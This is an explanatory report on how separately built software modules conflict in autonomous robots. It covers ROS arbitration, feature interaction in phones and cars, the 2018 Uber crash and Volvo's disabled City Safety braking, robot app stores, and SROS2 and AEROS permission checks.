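# Verifying the safety of interacting software modules in autonomous robots

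## What software modules in a robot are and how they conflict

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements, without a person steering it from moment to moment. Warehouse carts, drones, self-driving cars and robot vacuum cleaners are examples. Engineers almost always assemble a robot's software from modules, which are separately built pieces of software with their own inputs and outputs. Some modules come from the robot's maker, others from a parts supplier or a university group that put its code online years ago. Reusing modules saves a lot of work, but modules that are safe alone can be unsafe together, and each one was usually tested without the others it now runs beside.

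Much of this assembly happens in the Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of libraries and message-passing tools that runs on top of an ordinary operating system such as Linux. ROS also has a public index of reusable packages. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls it the de facto standard for robot development. The current generation is ROS 2.

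### From an order to the wheels

*Analysis and Mitigation of Function Interaction Risks in Robot Apps* (Xu, Zhang and Bao, 2021) divides a typical navigation application into perception, planning and control. Suppose a user orders a robot running such an application to drive to the kitchen. In perception, a localization program estimates the robot's position and heading from raw sensor readings, while another program builds a cost map, a grid that marks which patches of floor are free, blocked or risky. A planning program uses the position, the map and the kitchen's coordinates to compute the shortest passable route. In control, a path tracker compares the route with the robot's current position and outputs a stream of velocities, each giving a forward speed in metres per second and a turning speed in radians per second. A driver program converts each velocity into instructions for the motors.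 As the robot moves, the sensors return new readings and the cycle repeats.

For a robot with two driven wheels, the last conversion turns a forward speed v and a leftward turning rate ω into wheel speeds. If the wheels have radius r and are a distance b apart, the left wheel must spin at (v − ωb/2)/r and the right wheel at (v + ωb/2)/r. In ROS 2, ros2_control's *diff_drive_controller* does this conversion. Its example settings put the wheels 0.40 m apart with a radius of 0.02 m, so a command of 0.2 m/s forward and 0.5 rad/s to the left gives 5 rad/s on the left wheel and 15 rad/s on the right. The controller also stops the robot if no new command arrives for half a second (the default timeout), so that the robot does not keep rolling if the path tracker crashes.

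Each program in this chain is a node, which in ROS means a module that runs as its own process, although in ROS 2 one executable can hold several nodes. ROS 2's official tutorial *Understanding nodes* recommends that each node serve a single purpose, such as controlling the wheel motors. Nodes exchange most of their data over named channels called topics. Any node may publish messages on a topic, and every node that subscribes to it receives them. The path tracker publishes velocities on a topic conventionally named cmd_vel, and the wheel controller subscribes to it. Neither node refers to the other, so a developer can swap in a better path tracker without changing the wheel controller.

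A drawback of the same anonymity is that when several nodes publish on one topic, the receiver cannot tell which of them sent a given message, as Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*. ROS 2 also does not fix the order in which messages from different nodes arrive, so the order depends on processor load and network delay.

Engineers also call modules "features" or "skills". A feature is a module seen as a function that the user or maker wants, such as cruise control, emergency braking or safe landing, and it may take several nodes to provide one. A skill is a module that carries out one physical task, such as grasping a cup, when a planner calls it.

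### Two modules and one pair of wheels

A cleaning robot might have two modules that both publish velocity commands for the wheels. The path follower drives the robot along parallel stripes at 0.3 m/s and steers it back whenever it strays. The obstacle avoider publishes nothing until the range sensor detects something within 30 cm, then commands zero forward speed and a turn away from the obstacle. When active, each module publishes ten times a second on the same topic, and the wheel controller acts on the most recent message.

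Each module passes when tested alone. The path follower drives the robot in neat stripes across an empty floor, and the avoider stops the robot in front of a chair leg and turns it aside. When both modules run together and the chair leg stands on a stripe, their commands alternate. The two turns roughly cancel, and the forward speed averages about 0.15 m/s if the motors respond promptly. The robot hits the chair leg after two seconds. The wheel controller's half-second time-out doesn't prevent the collision, because new commands keep arriving before it expires.

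This is a direct interaction, in which one module affects another through shared data or a shared actuator. For example, in *Mechanism to prevent multiple publishers simultaneously publishing contradictory messages to a topic?*, forum user grouchy (2020) wanted an operator to be able to nudge a joystick while a trajectory planner was running, but worried that interleaved velocities would shake the robot. Another user replied that he had seen the problem many times, always from misconfiguration and never from malice. Chen and colleagues report a related problem in a robot-arm package, where a configuration assigned the same joint to several controllers and the arm could not be controlled.

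The usual remedy in ROS is a multiplexer, a node that receives commands from the competing publishers and passes only one stream to the wheel controller. The ROS Wiki documents one that ranks its inputs by priority and ignores any input that has stopped sending messages. The sample configuration of a newer version, ROS Index's *twist mux controller* (2026), gives manual commands priority 100, autonomous commands 10 and commands of unknown origin 1, with a time-out of 0.2 seconds on each. Deciding which module's command reaches the actuator by a rule like this is called arbitration.

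Suppose the cleaning robot gets a multiplexer that ranks the avoider above the path follower. The robot no longer hits the chair leg. It stops and turns until the sensor reports a clear view, and the avoider then stops sending commands. After 0.2 seconds the multiplexer lets the path follower's commands through again. They steer the robot back to its stripe, where the chair leg is, and the avoider overrides them again. The robot can repeat this until the battery is empty, without hitting anything but also without cleaning the floor beyond the chair.

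The remaining interaction is indirect, meaning that one module affects another by changing the robot's surroundings or motion. Each module moves the robot, which changes the sensor readings the other acts on. Indirect interactions are harder to find because the wiring diagram shows no connection between the modules. Xu and colleagues, who classify risks in ROS applications, give a similar pair from the navigation example. The cost map depends on the path tracker because the path tracker's commands determine where the robot goes and therefore what its sensors detect.

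Both failures come from a conflict, in which modules that each meet their own requirements cannot all meet them when run together. One requirement is to stay on the stripe and the other is to avoid the chair leg, and no sequence of wheel commands satisfies both while the stripe runs through the leg. Arbitration determines which requirement goes unmet. Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, describe existing methods as "winner-takes-all" for this reason. Satisfying both aims would mean changing a requirement, for example by letting the path follower bend its stripes around furniture.

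Even thorough tests of each module alone miss this failure, because it occurs only when both modules are running and an obstacle is in the wrong place. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) traces most such surprises to weak specifications, written by people who did not anticipate the other component. Testing the modules together is better, but a single pass proves little when message order varies between runs. In one bug that Chen and colleagues examined, a localization node released the memory of an old map when a new one arrived. If a laser scan came in at that moment, the node tried to read the released map and crashed, but the same test could pass repeatedly when the timing was different.

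Chen and colleagues searched 1,402 closed bug reports from ten ROS projects and confirmed 364, about a quarter, as interaction bugs. They studied 121 of these closely, of which 83 arose between nodes, 18 between software and hardware, and 20 between the robot and its environment. Not all 121 are conflicts in the sense used here. Eight came from mismatched names, where one node published on a channel to which no other node subscribed, and many others were similar mistakes in connecting modules. The study is good evidence that robots often fail where modules connect, but it doesn't measure how often modules conflict when they are connected properly and work as specified.

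### Telephones, cars and the arithmetic of combinations

Telephone engineers faced conflicts between software modules decades before roboticists did. According to Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999), computer-controlled exchanges made optional features possible in the 1960s, and companies kept adding them to the basic call. In one of her examples, Bob forwards all his calls to Carol, who has turned on Do Not Disturb. When Alice calls Bob, Carol's phone rings anyway because the exchange does not apply Do Not Disturb to forwarded calls. Zave calls any influence of one feature on another a feature interaction, and she stresses that many are desirable. For example, if two features can both handle a busy line, a rule that always picks the higher-priority one deliberately suppresses the other. The feature-interaction problem is to find the interactions, distinguish the good from the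 bad, and prevent only the bad.

Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, counted these interactions among eight common telephone features. The industry's documents already specified interactions for 20 of the 28 possible pairs. There were 37 interactions in total because some pairs interacted in more than one way.

Software modules also began to conflict in cars once cars contained a lot of software from separate suppliers. A cruise control set to 120 km/h and a speed limiter set to 100 km/h issue opposite commands for the same acceleration. Bocovich and Atlee (2014) use this as their basic example in *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions*. They also cite the 2010 Toyota Prius, whose braking features interacted in a way that reduced drivers' ability to brake and led to crashes and injuries.

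*Why Feature Dependencies Challenge the Requirements Engineering of Automotive Systems* (Vogelsang and Fuhrmann, 2017) analysed the driving and driver-assistance software of a planned BMW car. The software had 94 features linked by 1,451 dependencies, and only nine features had none. A dependency here means only that data flows from one feature to another, which is often harmless. The system was near the end of its development, yet when the researchers showed a sample of the dependencies to the BMW experts responsible for the features, the experts had not known about 58% of them and could not explain about one in ten.

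Nobody can test every combination of features, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten features give 45 pairs, 120 triples and 1,024 subsets, including the empty one. Twenty give 190 pairs and more than a million subsets. The subsets matter because owners can switch many features on and off, so each selection is in effect a different machine. The modules' internal states also multiply within each subset, so four modules with k states each have k⁴ combined states.

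These figures are upper limits, and *Morse*, by Millet, Day and Joyce, shows how ordinary knowledge about a car lowers them. A reversing assistant that brakes only in reverse gear cannot conflict with a cruise control that acts only in drive, so that pair needs no joint test. The paper's example also shows why checking pairs is not enough. Above 40 km/h, three of its four features can influence the car's speed at once: cruise control, collision avoidance, and a feature that pulls over for emergency vehicles.

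### Where engineers can act

The earliest chance to prevent conflicts is at installation, when someone decides which modules may go on the robot and what each may do. ROS leaves these decisions largely to the user. Xu and colleagues note that, unlike phone app stores, the platform does not check submitted code for security. ROS 2 has a security extension that lets an engineer list in advance which nodes may publish on a topic. This list blocks nodes that should not be publishing, but it cannot resolve the conflict in the cleaning robot, where both modules legitimately need to drive the wheels.

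Engineers can examine the combination of modules at design time, before it runs. One way is to write a contract for each module, which states what the module assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if the assumption holds. The avoider's contract might assume a speed of at most 0.3 m/s and guarantee that the robot stops short of any obstacle. Engineers can then see from the contract that a new path follower that drives at 0.5 m/s breaks the assumption. Another way is model checking, which automatically searches every reachable state of a model for violations of a stated property. The search can be quick when the model is small. In *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025), the checker searched all 19,264 states of a five-robot model in half a second. Telephone engineers have also used model checking. *Feature specification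 and automated conflict detection* (2003) reports a tool that found most of the known conflicts in a set of telephone features, and some new ones, in a few hours. Model-checking results apply to the robot only as far as the model matches it.

While the robot runs, arbitration can choose between commands, and a program called a monitor can check the system against a stated property, for instance that the robot never comes within 10 cm of an obstacle. The monitor needs no model of the other modules, and it works in situations the designers didn't foresee. But it only detects violations, so another part of the system has to stop the robot or change the command in time.

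After a failure, engineers can disable a module, restore an earlier version (a rollback) or repair the fault. Repairs are often routine. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the repairs for 73 of the 121 bugs fitted one of 22 recurring patterns, such as correcting a name or adding a missing check, while the other 48 bugs needed individual repairs.

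## The 2018 Uber crash and the two braking systems on one car

Engineers can end a conflict between two modules by switching one off. Uber did this with the two braking systems on its self-driving test cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of those cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors, computers and driving software. The software was driving at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit, and an Uber operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, when the car hit her at 39 mph.

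The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its conclusions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report's timings replace the slightly different ones in the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*.

### Why Uber switched off Volvo's braking

The car came from the factory with City Safety, a Volvo module that uses a radar and a camera to detect vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals ahead. It warns the driver of an impending collision and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. Uber's driving system had eight separate radars, several cameras and a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Uber's system could also brake, so the car had two separate modules that could stop it for the same pedestrian.

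City Safety worked normally when a person drove, but it switched off automatically when the operator engaged Uber's system. Volvo had given Uber the access needed to do this. The two companies gave the NTSB two reasons for switching it off. First, both sets of radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. A radar finds distance by timing the return of its own radio waves, and it can register a wave from a nearby radar as an echo. Second, the car's brake module had no way to assign priority if both systems sent it braking commands.

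The brake problem is a direct interaction, like the cleaning robot's, in which two sources send commands to one actuator with no multiplexer between them. The radar problem is indirect. Each radar sends radio waves into the space ahead of the car and so alters what the other receives, although no cable connects them. The NTSB describes this interference as a risk the companies foresaw and does not cite a measured fault.

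Switching off City Safety removed both problems at once. It also broke no federal safety standard, because none required automatic emergency braking.

### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's system first classified each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and the object's tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it). For example, the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along the lane. The system assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary.

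Whenever the system changed an object's classification, it dropped the tracking history and treated the object as new. The NTSB's timeline, based on the car's data, shows how often this happened.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path or action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar, as are all later classes) | Stationary |
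| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised |
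| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the emergency because it was going to turn right at the next intersection, not because of Herzberg.

A few seconds of position history would have shown the pedestrian moving sideways towards the car's lane, but the software discarded that history each time it reclassified her. Even when a classification lasted long enough for a new history to form, the prediction was still wrong because the software assumed that a "vehicle" or "bicycle" would continue along its own lane. No predicted path entered the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact.

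Even classifying the victim correctly would have helped only partly. The software did not assign a goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, although it could use their velocity to predict that they would cross if it continuously classified them as pedestrians. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing between intersections.

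The reclassifications fit the pattern of a conflict between modules, though NTSB does not describe them that way. A classifier can reasonably revise an object's class as new data arrive, but the path predictor could use the object's history only while its class stayed the same. In contract terms, the predictor assumed a stable class, which the classifier didn't guarantee. This mismatch was entirely within Uber's software, so switching off City Safety did not remove it.

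### Action suppression

At 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer around the object on the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as when avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, above 5 m/s³.

In an emergency, the system was programmed to withhold braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression." During that second, the system verified the hazard and calculated another path, and the operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist.

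The operator received no alert when the one-second delay began. According to the final report, the alert sounded only when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, written before the final report came out, instead states that the system alerted the driver during the delay.

If braking within its limits could still prevent the collision, the system then braked as hard as those limits allowed. If not, as in the Tempe crash, it sounded the alert and began to slow gradually. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard merely to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

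The limits on braking probably mattered more than the delay, which attracted much of the attention. Under the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. Braking immediately within that limit would have slowed the car by roughly ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or 8 mph. The Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it needs about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph, and it was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Full braking might just have stopped it in time if the brakes had responded instantly.

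The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking can be reasonable in a system under development, where engineers expect errors. It objected to combining this delay with the rule against braking to soften an impact.

### The operator, the company and the state

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, not a module conflict. She was distracted throughout the trip by her personal phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

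The NTSB listed three failings by Uber as contributing causes: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine closely when it rarely fails. The operator in the crash had completed the same route 73 times under computer control. Uber filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. It had no formal safety plan or safety division, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager.

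Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs also contributed to the crash, as did insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department. The state did not require Uber to apply for permission to test with an operator on board. IEEE Spectrum reports that a committee the governor had set up to oversee self-driving vehicles met only twice.

The NTSB found that the loss of City Safety removed a layer of protection and made testing riskier. Its statement of probable cause includes this loss only to the extent that Uber's poor risk assessment covers it.

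### What Volvo's system might have done

Volvo simulated the crash with City Safety switched on. Nobody knew Herzberg's exact movements, so Volvo varied her walking speed and crossing angle to make 20 versions. City Safety identified that she was on a collision course when she was 50 metres away. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started to brake at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

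City Safety would thus have braked only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised an emergency. Much of the difference in outcome comes from what each system did next.

The simulation favored Volvo's City Safety system by assuming perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The results also fit poorly with the system's stated limits. Its pedestrian function worked at up to 43 mph, about the car's speed at that moment, and could reduce speed by at most 28 mph. That would leave an impact speed of about 15 mph, rather than below 10 mph as simulated.

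Independent tests give some support to the idea that City Safety, Volvo's own braking system, could have helped. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 at the crash speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In earlier tests by Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of braking technology avoided a crossing adult dummy at up to 60 km/h (37 mph), which is slower than the Uber car was travelling. The NTSB concluded only that City Safety might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

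A more important limit is that these results are for Volvo's system on its own, whereas Uber's car would have had a second set of radars transmitting on the same frequencies. The tests show what protection Uber gave up, but not how much of it would have remained if Uber had simply left City Safety on.

### Running both systems together

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two operators in each car. City Safety's collision warning and emergency braking now stayed on while Uber's system drove. Uber had moved its radars to a frequency that did not interfere with Volvo's, and the two companies had agreed which system takes priority when both command emergency braking. The priority depends on circumstances that NTSB does not specify.

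Both conflicts could therefore be solved while keeping both modules, and the companies did this within nine months. Switching City Safety off had been a quicker way to make the car controllable.

Uber also changed its own software. The system now keeps an object's tracking history when it reclassifies the object, and it can predict that a pedestrian will cross outside a crosswalk. Uber shortened action suppression in stages and then removed it. The car now brakes hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. The jerk limit is 20 m/s³, so braking can reach 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds.

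When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, the system classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber reported that this would have prevented the crash. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, notes that this version contained other changes, so the result does not show which change was decisive. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression. That is encouraging, but Uber was testing at 25 mph on a single loop, and the car in Tempe was travelling at nearly twice that speed.

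The NTSB found that Uber had disabled Volvo's City Safety warning and braking functions "without replacing their full capabilities", though it did not object to disabling them in itself. Unlike City Safety, Uber's system would not brake to reduce the severity of a collision. Disabling City Safety also changed the operator's job. In an ordinary XC90, City Safety is a backup for an inattentive driver, but in Uber's car the operator was the backup for the software and had no backup if they were inattentive.

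A new safety analysis would have exposed this gap by listing every hazard that City Safety had covered and identifying who or what covered it now, up to what speed and on what assumptions. In March 2018, protecting a person crossing the road at night often depended on the attention of one employee. Uber had kept two in the car until the autumn of 2017, when it removed the second after a new tablet made it easier to log events. Each of these changes had a technical or practical reason, but Uber had no safety plan that would have made anyone examine their combined effect. Some drones and aircraft instead keep a simple, verified controller ready to take over from an untrusted one.

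Switching City Safety back on created another combination, which needed its own analysis. The priority rule, for instance, could favor the wrong system in a situation that neither company had considered. Engineers can look for such situations in simulation before a car goes on the road.

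## Robot app stores, permissions and the law on installed software

Uber's engineers knew that their test car had two braking systems, and they decided which could run. The owner of a humanoid robot who installs a dance from a phone app makes a similar decision, usually without knowing what other software the robot runs. Whether the result is safe depends largely on how the module was checked between the developer's computer and the robot.

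### The ROS app manager

Roboticists planned app stores for robots long before companies opened them. *Robot App Store Design*, an undated set of notes on the ROS Wiki, describes how the owner of a PR2 (a two-armed research robot) would find a T-shirt-folding app, click "Install" and put the robot in front of a table full of T-shirts.

Each app for the ROS app manager of the 2010s came with a short text file. ROS Wiki lists its four entries as a description, a platform such as "pr2" or "turtlebot", a launch file that starts the app's nodes, and an interface file naming the parts of the app that computers outside the robot can reach. If the owner set the robot's type to PR2, ROS Index's *app manager* offered only the apps whose platform entry was PR2.

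A later version matched apps by function as well. In an example from ROS Wiki's *The Appable Robot*, a robot declares that it offers navigation through a standard interface, and an app can then use it whatever the robot's model. The manager checked that the robot had every function the app needed, started those functions with the app and stopped them afterwards. It could also install apps automatically, but ROS Index's *rocon app manager* shows that this setting was off by default and that the default list of permitted packages held only the project's own collection.

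The designers allowed only one app to run at a time, so two apps can never command the same wheels at once. Multitasking, they wrote, "is a pandora's box of problems to open". Conflicts can still arise inside an app, or between shared functions such as navigation, which run in parallel and have to manage their own conflicts. The cleaning robot's path follower and obstacle avoider would probably belong to a single app, so the rule would not have protected the robot from the chair leg.

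The store's designers left security for later. The open questions at the end of their notes include "Do we deal with security at all?"

### The stores of 2026

OpenMind, a robotics software company, opened its app store in January 2026 for robots from ten manufacturers. According to Robotics and Automation News, the store started with five apps, all written by OpenMind. Outside developers can also publish there.

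The apps run on OM1, OpenMind's open-source robot software. In the example that new developers try first, OM1 turns webcam pictures into text captions and sends them to a language model, which returns commands for movement, speech and facial expression. A developer creates a new behaviour by writing a configuration file that specifies the inputs, the possible actions and a prompt for the language model. The file fixes what the robot can do, but the language model's output determines when the robot does it, so a reviewer cannot predict all of the robot's behaviour from the file.

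The developer page for OpenMind's OM1 software assumes that the manufacturer's software will carry out movement commands and monitor the battery and temperature. The page does not mention app review, signatures or permissions. Release notes from March 2026 list a new command that lets developers "validate" a configuration. Such a command can catch a malformed file but is unlikely to catch an unwise prompt.

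Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, began publicly testing its store in December 2025 and opened it as UniStore in May 2026. Owners use a phone app to download movements such as dancing and boxing. CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem* (2026) reports that the store works with the G1 humanoid if its system software is recent enough. Rambler's *Unitree открыла маркетплейс навыков для гуманоидов и робособак*, a Russian report, also lists the H1 humanoid and two robot dogs. It reports that the store had 24 movements at launch and that outside developers may publish their own.

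*A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) describes everything in UniStore as "static playback", meaning that the robot repeats a fixed movement without adapting it to the situation. *Humanoid robots get an app store, lowering barrier to play, creativity* (eHangzhou, 2025) instead describes the downloads as trained models. Both descriptions can be right if a model keeps the robot balanced while it follows a fixed sequence. Either way, a robot running a boxing routine that was safe in an empty studio can hit someone in a living room.

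The launch coverage does not make clear who tests for this. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree launches humanoid robot motion App Store for robot skills* notes that a report by the trade newspaper Digitimes does not cover review procedures, simulation requirements or update policies. It argues that operators will want to know how Unitree handles approval and rollback before they treat downloads as routine.

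LimX Dynamics, based in Shenzhen, launched its Skill Store in November 2026. On stage, founder Zhang Wei told a robot to hand him the water on the table, which it could do only after he uploaded a grasping skill through the store. *逐际动力最新发布技能商城，5分钟就能教会机器人新动作* (2026), an article from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that users can download, upload and call skills. They can also film a movement with a phone and have the robot learn it, usually in under ten minutes. The article does not mention review, signing or sandboxing.

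LimX's store comes closest to raising the problem of interacting modules. The robot's reasoning software manages the installed skills, such as grasping, and can combine them in an order that their developers didn't try. A dance, by contrast, starts when the owner asks for it and stops when the music ends.

Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models, also launched a store in May 2026 for its small Reachy Mini robot, with around 200 apps, according to Axios' *Hugging Face launches robot app store* (2026). The company's chief executive built one of them, an office receptionist, in less than two hours. Wandelbots, which makes software for industrial robots, documents the steps for publishing to its app store more openly than most. A developer fills in a manifest (a file that describes the app) and uploads the app with a command-line tool. Wandelbots' *Publish an app to the NOVA app store*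 starts after the developer has "built and tested" the app.

A launch report that doesn't mention safety review is weak evidence that the company has none. The reports do show that the companies chose to advertise how quickly an owner can add a skill.

### What four common checks establish

Suppose the cleaning robot's path follower and obstacle avoider came from different developers through a store that applied every check familiar from phones.

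The store would first check each module's signature. The developer's computer runs the package through a hash function, which reduces it to a short number that changes if anyone alters the package, and signs that number with a private key. The robot recalculates the number and uses the matching public key to check it against the signature. If the check succeeds, the package is exactly what the key's holder signed. A signed package may still contain mistakes, and anyone who steals the private key can sign any package with it.

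A compatibility check compares a module's manifest with the robot. For example, a path follower might need a position estimate, a map and two driven wheels. If the robot has all three, the module will start and receive its inputs. The check won't show whether the module was tuned for a lighter robot that stops in half the distance, unless the manifest includes that information.

The owner next sees the permission list. Both modules request permission to command the wheels, and the avoider also requests access to the range sensor. The owner has to judge whether these requests are reasonable, which can be hard. In an example from the old ROS design notes, an owner wants to install a "dance off" app but declines when he sees that it requires the camera. He is suspicious because he thought the app only ran a scripted dance. Earlier in the notes, the app's developer explains that the robot needs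 the camera to see the person it is dancing with.

A sandbox enforces the list of permissions by running the module in a closed-off part of the computer, where it can reach only the files, devices and network connections that the owner or store has approved. A path follower in a sandbox cannot read the owner's photographs, even if an attacker takes it over. But the sandbox restricts only what the module can reach through the computer. A module with permission to drive the wheels can still move the robot anywhere and so change what every other module senses.

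The robot still hits the chair leg even though both modules pass all four checks, because each check examines one module at a time and the fault is in how the two modules share control of the wheels. Withdrawing one module's permission to drive would end the conflict, but the robot would then stop either cleaning or avoiding furniture.

A store could test modules in pairs, but this would take many tests. The 200 or so apps in Hugging Face's store make about 19,900 pairs, and each new app adds about 200 more. The old ROS rule of one app at a time has an advantage here, since it removes the need for most of those tests.

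### Certificates and permission files in ROS 2

ROS 2 can enforce permissions between nodes through its security extension, SROS2, which is off by default. SROS2 builds on the security standard of DDS, the messaging system that most ROS 2 robots use.

An engineer first creates a signing authority for the robot, which issues a private key and an identity certificate to each enclave (a security identity shared by one or more nodes). The engineer also writes a permission file for each enclave, listing which topics its nodes may publish on and which they may subscribe to, and the authority signs this file too. When two processes find each other on the network, each checks the other's certificate, makes the other prove that it holds the matching private key, and reads its permission file. If these checks pass, they agree on keys to encrypt their messages. A node without permission to publish on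 cmd_vel, the usual topic for wheel velocities, then cannot command the wheel controller.

A process without valid security files fails to start in "enforce" mode but starts without protection in "permissive" mode. Nodes that run in the same process normally share an enclave, so a camera driver running in the path tracker's process gains the path tracker's permission to drive.

Researchers have also found weaknesses in the design and the software. *Network Reconnaissance and Vulnerability Excavation of Secure DDS Systems* (White, Caiazza and colleagues, 2019) showed that processes exchanged their permission files unencrypted when they first made contact. An eavesdropper could use these files to work out which nodes communicate with each other and choose a target. *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reported four vulnerabilities in SROS2 that could give an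 attacker permissions or information the engineer had not granted.

Even flawless access control would restrict nodes only by topic name. A node allowed to publish on cmd_vel can send any speed at any time, regardless of what other nodes are publishing there. SROS2 can stop an outside developer's malicious or faulty node from commanding the wheels, but it doesn't resolve the cleaning robot's conflict.

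### AEROS

*AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a research design for robots that gain abilities through installable modules, checks every action a module requests while the robot runs. A single program, the agent, keeps the robot's memory and makes all its decisions. The modules contain skills that the agent can call, but they cannot start anything themselves. A separate layer between the agent and the motors, the runtime, enforces the safety rules.

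The researchers define a module as a five-part tuple, E = (C, S, M, P, D). The examples in the table are for a module that cleans tables. Those for C and S follow one of the researchers' test tasks, and the others are invented.

| Part | Contents | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | Capabilities, or what the robot can do with the module | Clean a table |
| S | Skills, the executable steps, with defined inputs and outputs | Clear clutter, wipe the surface, verify that it is clean |
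| M | Optional models and links to other tools | A model that recognises stains |
| P | Permission declarations | May use the camera, arm and gripper |
| D | Dependencies and metadata such as version and compatibility | Version 1.2, needs an arm with seven joints |

A module passes through five stages: install, configure, activate, deactivate and remove. Before installation, a tool checks that the package is complete, that its dependencies are consistent and that its interfaces are correct. Installation adds the module to a register. Activation makes its skills visible to the agent, and deactivation hides them without uninstalling the module, so an operator can withdraw a suspect module and restore it later. The pre-installation checks compare a module only with its own declarations and its dependencies, so two modules that don't depend on each other can both pass without anyone having considered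 them together.

The declarations in P grant nothing by themselves. When the agent calls a skill and the skill requests an action a, the runtime applies the robot's current policy Π, a set of rules that the operator can change without touching the module:

Π(a) = a if the action satisfies every rule, and Π(a) = ⊥ (blocked) otherwise.

The runtime first checks for an override by the operator, then checks the permissions that the module declared, and finally checks the risk level of the skill and the actuators it would use. If the table-cleaning module requested a knife that the operator had ruled out, the runtime would deny the request and log the refusal.

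To test this check, the researchers sent the runtime 18 types of request, some valid and some invalid. The invalid ones included requests for the knife, for skills that did not exist, and for a dumpling-making skill while the table-cleaning module was in charge. The researchers repeated the set 100 times, for a total of 1,800 checks. The runtime blocked every invalid request and accepted every valid one.

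Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this result holds by construction. The test counts a request as invalid if it breaks a rule, and the runtime blocks any request that breaks a rule, so correct code can't produce any other score. The rules are also deterministic, so the 99 repetitions add nothing to the first 18 checks. The test is useful for finding programming errors in the rule checker, but it couldn't have found a request that obeys every rule and still causes harm, which is what happens when two approved modules conflict.

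The other trials measured how often the robot finished its task. In a physics simulation, a robot arm made dumplings, cleaned a table and fetched an object, while the researchers made certain steps fail at random 30% to 40% of the time. They ran 100 trials for each task and method. AEROS completed all of them. The paper's abstract gives 92–93% for two established methods, behaviour trees and a planner called ProgPrompt, and 67–73% for a fixed sequence of steps with no second attempts. On individual tasks, the two established methods ranged from 90% to 95%, and the fixed sequence from 57% to 73%.

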